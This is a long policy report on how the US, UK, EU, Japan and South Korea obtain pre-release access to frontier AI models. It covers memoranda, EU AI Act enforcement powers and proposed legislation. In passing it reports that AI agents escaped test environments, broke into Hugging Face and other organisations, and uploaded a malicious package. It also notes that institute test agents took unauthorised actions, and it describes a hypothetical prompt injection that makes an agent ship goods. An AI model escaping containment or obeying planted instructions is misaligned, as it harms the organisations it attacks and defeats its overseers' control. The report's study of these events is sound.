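Records of the June conversations would help most in judging whether OpenAI consented or was pressured. If an official mentioned export controls to OpenAI, or if the company's lawyers warned that a refusal might bring a letter like Anthropic's, that would be strong evidence of pressure. If OpenAI's own safety staff had wanted a slower release before the White House called, consent would be the better explanation. The House members asked Lutnick whether officials had invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily before the order, and whether he planned to send similar letters to other developers. Full answers would show how closely requests are linked to orders.

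It would also help to know whether officials make the same request of every developer whose model reaches a given level, and what has to change before they withdraw it. A company that knows the conditions can decide whether to meet them, rather than having to keep guessing what will satisfy the officials.

The most convincing evidence that a developer can refuse would be a refusal that brought no penalty. Meta, the holdout in June, comes closest, since no penalty became public. But it said it hoped to sign, and its models may have worried officials less than Fable did. No developer with a model as good at hacking as Mythos is known to have launched it on its own schedule after the White House asked it to wait, which would be a harder test.

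## How does the United Kingdom get access to models?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needs developers' consent to see unreleased models, and most of those developers are American. A developer that refuses UK AISI access risks bad publicity and a worse relationship with the British government, but no penalty, whereas CAISI is part of a department that can restrict the developer's exports. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to temporarily withhold new models from the institute, and at least one appears to have complied.

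### From Bletchley to routine testing

British access began with promises from the companies. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The chair's statement recording this agreement gave no government an enforceable right to a model. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute the same month.

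The promises took time to have an effect. Politico reported in April 2024 that several of the companies had still not let the institute test models before release. Google DeepMind seems to have moved faster, since *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) dates the company's testing work with the institute from November 2023. By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI. A month later, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos, though "engaged with" could mean less than a full test.

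### What the published memoranda say

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, published memoranda of understanding with three developers. The memoranda are short and mostly cover topics other than safety testing.

The main project in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is to use AI to help people find government information and services online. Under a clause about the institute, Anthropic and DSIT "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and work together to reduce the risks. The clause does not mention testing or access to models.

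DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative. The two sides will work together to understand and reduce security risks, and this work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Much of the rest is about using OpenAI's models in government and business, and building data centres. OpenAI describes the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" these subjects.

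DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the strongest wording on access. Under it, Google DeepMind will provide the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models", but the text does not define "priority" or promise access before release.

| Subject | Anthropic (February 2025) | OpenAI (July 2025) | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
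|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Continued research with UK AISI | Possible information-sharing programme and safety research | Priority access to models, joint research, exchange of technical information |
| Public services | Online government information | Possible projects in areas such as justice, defence and education | Possible "Gemini for Government" offer, and a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum |
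| Science | Opportunities to explore | Possible research infrastructure | Priority access for British scientists to the company's research tools, and support for automated laboratories |
| Investment and infrastructure | Supply chains, support for start-ups | Possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | Support for a wider US-UK technology deal |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
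| Legally binding | No | No | No |

All three memoranda state that they are "voluntary, not legally binding". A company could therefore ignore the safety clause, or the government could decide not to buy the company's products, without breaching a contract.

The Google DeepMind text also disclaims any financial commitment and states that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for government work. This is sensible because the government may become a large customer of a company whose models it also tests. But the precaution covers only purchasing, and nothing in the memoranda protects the institute from pressure from a minister who does not want a harsh report to upset a partner.

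The memorandum is with Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, where the US government can put pressure on it, even though Google DeepMind's London headquarters might make it seem the one frontier developer within easy reach of British law.

### The agreements the public can't read

UK AISI tests models under documents other than the memoranda, and it does not appear to have published those documents. It is therefore unclear how long before release it receives a model, whether developers must supply versions with weaker safeguards, or who decides what the public may learn. The published memoranda apply "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which allows for enforceable contracts on matters such as confidentiality but doesn't prove that any exist.

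The companies have disclosed a few details. On the day DSIT published its memorandum with Google DeepMind, the company announced a separate research memorandum with the institute. Isaac and Larter say it covers shared access to the company's "proprietary models, data and ideas" and joint publications. The research will examine how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how models affect people's wellbeing, and how AI may affect the labour market. Microsoft has called its agreement with the institute similar to the one it signed with CAISI in May 2026, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

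### What the institute publishes

UK AISI publishes more about its work than about its agreements. It has published a report on trends in frontier AI, blog posts on particular evaluations, an account of its own mistakes in the July 2026 cyber tests, and academic papers, including a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. In a comparison of open and closed models, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

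This work is useful to outsiders, but much of it, such as testing open models, does not depend on privileged access. When the institute published its first results on leading models in May 2024, it identified them by colour instead of name, so readers could learn what such models could do but not which company had the weakest safeguards.

Developers usually hear the results before the public does, as they did in the 2024 joint tests. The institute does not seem to have published a general rule on whether a developer may read a draft report, correct it or ask for cuts. Some consultation is reasonable, since a report could expose a trade secret or show criminals how to get past a safeguard. But an institute that needs access to the company's next model has a reason to give way over wording, and without a published rule outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

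### Money, staff and bargaining power

The British government has tried to make working with the institute worthwhile for developers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute, and that Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The government put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils in its latest Budget, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office. The statement did not specify how much of that would go to the institute.

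Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and attracting leading technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests. A developer that works with the institute gets free, skilled criticism from people whose methods other governments already follow.

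Developers can get some of this testing elsewhere, though. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. A large budget can pay for good testers, but it doesn't oblige developers to give them models. CAISI has far less money, but it didn't lose access in September.

The close relationship with developers has also raised doubts about independence. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a 2026 letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance*. ARIA does not run the institute, but both draw on the same small group of experts and companies.

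### The 2024 memorandum with the United States

Britain's other route to American models is through the US government. On 1 April 2024, the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding that their institutes would work together to develop tests for the most advanced models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes the agreement as carrying out the commitments of the Bletchley summit. The institutes planned to share information, exchange staff, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. That autumn, they also jointly tested two unreleased American models.

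The announced terms cover cooperation between the institutes. They do not require either government to share access to a model that a company has given it, or specify who tests first. These omissions seemed unimportant in 2024, when the two institutes were testing the same models at about the same time.

The Trump administration renewed the relationship in September 2025 as part of a broad technology deal that also covers nuclear energy. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the British government commits both sides to advancing the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI. They are to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The clause again does not specify the order of testing, an omission that mattered a year later.

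### September 2026: American testers first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June.

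Earlier that month, Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the wider request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. British testers can use a model once it is on sale, as any customer can, but they lose the chance to report a flaw before launch, and perhaps also access to versions with weaker safeguards.

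The American official explained that the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official also told Politico that the developers were "American companies", and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security argument has some force. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each extra organisation that holds it before the fixes are ready adds to the risk of theft or misuse. But the British testers might also find flaws that the Americans miss, and find others sooner.

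The claim about policy is harder to assess. UK AISI had tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June, so the White House had not previously kept the British out of every pre-release test. The official may have meant only that Americans should go first. Similarly, under Executive Order 14409, the US government sees a model before other trusted partners do. Going second can mean missing the pre-release period altogether. If a developer allows five weeks for outside testing and US agencies use the order's full 30 days, the British get less than a week.

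### The reversal

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could then give the institute early access again without coming into conflict with the White House. Citing the same *Telegraph* report, Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) says that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes and that the change restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher describes the request as an order, but the other accounts call it a request.

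Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic began withholding it before Politico published its story.

The reversal allows companies to share models with Britain but doesn't require them to. Neither the White House nor the two companies responded when Reuters asked about it, and neither government appears to have published the terms, so it is unclear whether Americans still test first or whether the White House might make the same request about a later model.

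Since then the British government has asked for more cooperation without demanding it. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and that they might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute had just warned him in a letter, with considerable uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. His office said he was "offering" developers the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

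### The case for keeping access voluntary

Ministers have mostly defended the present system as part of a wider approach in which existing regulators deal with AI where people use it, such as in hospitals or banks, and the institute supplies evidence. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, Lloyd of Effra (2025), replying for the government in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's work as scientific research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems.

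A cooperative developer can also provide help that is hard to write into law. It can lend engineers, explain odd results, switch off filters for a test and mention problems before anyone asks. A developer acting under compulsion may send only what the statute names, and send it through its lawyers. The institute gained its current access without any such law, and a badly designed one could make that access worse.

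Britain also has limited leverage over companies based abroad. Parliament could forbid them to sell an untested model in the UK, but a company might respond by launching there later than elsewhere, which would harm British users. The US government, which opposes foreign regulation of American AI, could also retaliate.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to support Britain's private testing industry, for instance by helping to set requirements that the national accreditation service could use to certify testing firms. They also want more research on ways to verify developers' claims and to trace what AI agents do. This would give the institute useful work that no foreign government could interrupt. But it wouldn't show ministers what a model can do before its release, which is the main reason for early access.

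### The case for a legal duty

The best argument for a statute is what happened in September, when the institute lost access without having done anything to offend the companies. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The UK also has no power to stop a dangerous model and no mandatory reporting when something goes wrong, according to the report.

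The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argued in July that access alone would not be enough. It wants a dedicated regulator that can compel developers to provide models, set conditions for public release and intervene when a model causes harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It says UK AISI has excellent technical staff but no connection to anyone who can act on their findings. If UK AISI discovered a serious danger a week before launch and the developer released the model anyway, ministers could object publicly, but no AI law would let them stop the release.

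A statutory duty to give the institute access would protect that access against informal pressure, but not against a determined American government. In September the White House made a request, so a developer with such a duty could have answered that British law left it no choice. But the Commerce Department could have replied with an export-control order like the one it sent Anthropic in June. Even if the order was weak in court, an American company caught between it and a British statute would probably obey Washington and delay its British launch.

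A duty on companies to provide models would also raise the standard expected of the institute, whose test agents took unauthorised actions in July. A company can stop cooperating with a tester it considers careless. If Parliament removed that choice, it would need to set rules for how the institute contains the models it receives.

### The state of legislation

No government bill would give UK AISI a right to test models. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the party has not introduced them. Ministers have recently sounded more open to the idea. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee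 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Parliament has two relevant bills before it, and neither is an access law as its supporters describe it:

- The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September as a private member's bill, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Such bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. The government will not support this one, although it is considering narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.
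- The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has the government's backing and is much more likely to pass. It tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also planned amendments on reporting AI-related breaches. These duties fall on the organisations that attackers might target, and would not require a developer to show anyone an unreleased model.

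Pressure for a broader law is growing in Parliament. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their models. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so a law that met its objections could still leave the institute able to test models only when developers invite it to.

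## What can the European Commission demand, and what has it agreed?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to hand over a general-purpose AI model for testing and fine developers that refuse. CAISI and the UK institute have neither power. By early December, the Commission had sent many requests for information but had not announced a fine, a restriction or a compulsory test.

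The Commission's powers are much weaker before a model's release, when American and British testers can still warn the developer. The EU AI Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not they have an office in the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

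All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, help companies that build on their models understand those models, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. There are some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

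Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties, and the Commission delegates the work to its AI Office. A national regulator can ask the Commission to act.

### The four powers

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a developer for the records that the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of the possible fines. A developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is misleading.

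Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. To check compliance, the office must first find the developer's documents insufficient. It can skip that step when investigating a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the European Commission's procedural rules, allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a conversation. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see the test questions. CAISI had similar secrecy when it tested GLM-5.2, but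 only because Z.ai had published the model's weights.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for a withdrawal, but the withdrawal must still be "necessary and appropriate". If a developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made a similar agreement with Anthropic by letter in June, though no statute provided for it.

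Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request made under these articles. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaking the Act's underlying rules or supplying incorrect information.

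### The year without enforcement

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel during the first year. The Commission also held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers discuss their safety practices with its staff.

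The Commission still prefers dialogue. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a note on what would change in August, it calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. It may have little choice. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people, and a unit of that size cannot closely examine every frontier model. Dialogue also gets answers faster than a legal dispute would.

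### What protects the developer

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can read the documents the Commission cites, with other companies' secrets blacked out. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents, but may not show them to their client. These rights begin only with the preliminary findings, so a developer may spend months answering questions before seeing the evidence against it.

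The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 94 of the *EU AI Act* adopts further protections from the EU's product-safety rules, which normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority imposes a measure such as a product withdrawal.

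A developer can also object to an outside expert the Commission appoints to test its model. The Commission must consider whether the expert has had a contract with that developer, or any other, in the past 12 months. This could exclude some of the best-qualified people, since the leading nonprofit evaluators, some of whose staff sit on the scientific panel, regularly work with developers.

The procedural rules allow the Commission to move much faster in an emergency. Before it opens a case, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement. None of the four articles mentions interim measures, so a developer would probably argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the EU's legislators had not granted. Even so, a developer would be better placed than Anthropic was in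 June, because the Commission would have to identify a breach of a published law and a court could suspend the order.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the nearest European equivalent to the agreements that CAISI signs with developers. The main difference is that the Code is public. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

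Independent experts drafted the code, and the AI Office oversaw the process. Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice* reports that nearly 1,000 participants contributed, from AI companies, other industries, universities and civil society. Work began on 30 September 2024. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and two months late. Campaign groups complained that developers had separate meetings with the drafters and therefore more influence than other participants. Developers had an interest in weaker terms, but the drafters also needed to know what companies could realistically measure and report.

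Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

Signatories with the most advanced models have to send the AI Office a good deal of information:

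| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model has reached, or will reach, the systemic-risk threshold (required by the Act itself) | Within two weeks |
| The company's safety and security framework, which explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable | Within five business days of confirming it |
| A report on each model, with test results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing it | By release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
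| An updated report on the company's most capable models | Usually at least every six months |
| A first report on a serious incident | Within two days for major disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm |

Signatories must give the AI Office the framework and model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. An American company might therefore have to withhold the results of a classified US test. Under the code, developers should also use independent outside evaluators, unless their model resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

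A developer could submit its model report and release the model on the same day, because the AI Office does not approve reports before launch. But unlike CAISI, the AI Office can respond to a dangerous omission in the report by demanding more documents, testing the model or seeking its withdrawal.

### What a signature proves

A signature shows that a company has promised to follow the code, not that it has done so or that its models are safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and their agents still broke into other organisations' systems.

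Signing the code has some legal value because the Act lets a developer rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office can then begin by checking whether the company has done what it promised. A developer that hasn't signed, such as Meta, must demonstrate compliance another way, and the Commission has warned that such companies may get more questions. The code is not a contract, so the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking one of its terms unless it finds that the company also breached the Act.

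The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This presumably favours a company that tried to keep its commitments, but the text does not rule out a larger fine for one that signed the code and then ignored them.

### The standards bodies

CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards organisations, are supposed to provide standards that are firmer than the code. Both are private associations of national standards bodies, and a joint committee, JTC 21, works on AI. They cannot demand access to a model, and they do not test models or supervise developers.

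Their influence comes from harmonised standards. The Commission asks for a standard, committees of experts draft it, and the national bodies vote on it. If the Commission then accepts the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must treat the company as complying with the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The code gives no such presumption, and the Act lets developers rely on a code only until a relevant harmonised standard exists.

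No harmonised standard for frontier models appears to exist yet. The Commission originally requested standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and even those are late. Partly because of this delay, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, most of those rules will now apply from December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, so the code will have to serve for frontier models until a standard exists.

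The Code of Practice may stay in use for a long time, because a European standard often takes years to write. A standard that named particular tests would soon be out of date, since some of the benchmarks CAISI used in 2026 could no longer distinguish between the best models. If the standard only told developers to use good tests, they would be presumed to comply with the law in return for doing very little. Company experts also do much of the drafting, since they have the knowledge and the time. The public should at least be able to read the finished standard. Standards bodies had usually sold harmonised standards, but in 2024 the Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

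### Access to Mythos

In the spring of 2026 the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model but could not yet demand it. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had already offered the Commission access to a new model, according to *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that once the AI Office had its powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

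On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations tested Mythos before wider release. This was closer to an offer than to the agreement described in news reports. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the two sides still had to settle the terms for "secure access". Officially, the Commission welcomed only "potential future access", and neither side appears to have published any terms.

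Anthropic's consent was necessary because Articles 91 to 93 did not yet apply. Even if they had, the Commission might have had trouble using them, since only selected organisations had access to Mythos and it was unclear whether the model was on the EU market. ENISA also has no power of its own under Article 92.

Nothing came of the offer for three months. Less than two weeks after the Bloomberg report, the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the controls as a "kill switch" that had become real. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out a week earlier.

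The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes the pressure on Anthropic in the meantime. Thirty members of the European Parliament called in May for ENISA to get access, and the company declined an invitation to a public hearing, saying the notice was too short. The Commission has not said whether the approach of its new powers influenced Anthropic. It probably did, since Anthropic knew a refusal might bring a formal demand. But OpenAI volunteered access before the powers existed, which suggests that developers may also cooperate for commercial reasons or to win goodwill.

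ENISA's tests are not an evaluation under the AI Act. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version of Mythos 5 the agency received or how strong its safeguards were. It is also unclear what would happen if ENISA found something alarming, though the AI Office could use the finding as a reason to open its own inquiry. In October the Commission also confirmed that ENISA and its own Joint Research Centre were testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*).

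### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The inquiries concern the incidents of summer 2026 in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of test environments. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a Claude model attacked three organisations. In September Anthropic added that Mythos 5 had reached the internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

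The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, Article 92 allows the office to test a model for compliance.

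Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The panel was holding a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

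On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open them in December, but the decision might be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Opening a case would not mean that either company had broken the law, and the Commission could later close it without a fine.

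The Commission also wants to know whether the agents attacked any organisation based in the EU. The answer could matter because the Act addresses systemic risks "at Union level". Hugging Face is headquartered in New York but has a large office in Paris.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the two incidents, because both happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports their argument, since it excludes models still in development.

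The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and that this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company would be in breach for misjudging the danger, and the test itself could remain exempt. Both companies have accepted in the Code of Practice that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, though a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

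The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory for its intended purpose. An agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into a real company does not fit that definition well, even though it is acting in the real world.

Whether the exemption applies may depend on which models escaped and when. If a model was already on the EU market, later tests did not take place "before" its release, so the exemption is much harder to invoke. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, though it is unclear whether any were in the EU. OpenAI seems to have a better defence, because at least one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased.

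If the companies' reading is right, the Act could impose duties on a university researcher who shares a small model but none on a frontier developer whose unreleased model hacks another company. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may become liable when they publish code or models with their papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, because publication can end their exemption.

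The timing also makes it harder to fine OpenAI. It disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, and EU law generally forbids a penalty that did not apply at the time of the offence. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's poor controls continued after that date. Its questions about how the companies now contain and test their models may be the best way to find out.

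## What do governments in Asia, Canada and Australia do?

Japan and Australia have signed memoranda with frontier developers, but these do not oblige anyone to hand over a model. South Korea has signed similar memoranda and also requires by law that developers of very large models report to a ministry. China is the only one of these countries where companies must satisfy officials in a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Its system is mostly about what a model may say, with little on hacking or weapons.

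### Japan

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) notes that the government's 2024 innovation strategy made the institute the country's central institution for AI safety.

Japan's AI Safety Institute has signed memoranda of cooperation (MOCs) with two American developers and published a short summary of each. It signed with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to the institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) ("We have signed an MOC with Anthropic"), the two sides will exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate the "capabilities, limitations, and risks of AI models". The memorandum with OpenAI, signed on 29 May 2026, is more tentative. The institute's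 *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes an agreement to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, and to exchange views on safety in particular industries.

Neither summary mentions access to a model before or after release. The full texts might, but a young institute that had obtained early access to Claude or GPT would probably have announced it. Anthropic's *Opening our Tokyo office* also describes work on evaluation methods and following new trends. The summaries do not specify whether the memoranda are binding, though such documents usually are not.

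The Japan AI Safety Institute mainly writes guidance. It has published evaluation tools and guides on what to evaluate and how to red-team a system. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is a typical example. The book rates a company's AI system on how well staff can see what it is doing and how easily they can stop or change it. In one hypothetical case, an outside report contains hidden instructions that make a company's AI agent ship goods without authorisation. One supplier blames unexpected commands, another reports normal operation, and the company never finds the cause and returns to manual work. The institute recommends monitoring the traffic between a system's parts so that staff can isolate the faulty one. This advice is useful to companies that use AI, but it doesn't give the Japanese government any information about unreleased frontier models.

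### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT administers it. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials described the Act's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. The EU's duties began in August 2025, though South Korea may be the first single country to have them.

The duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That is ten times the EU's threshold. Article 32 requires the operator to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister, according to Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The law also covers foreign companies whose systems affect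 people or markets in South Korea.

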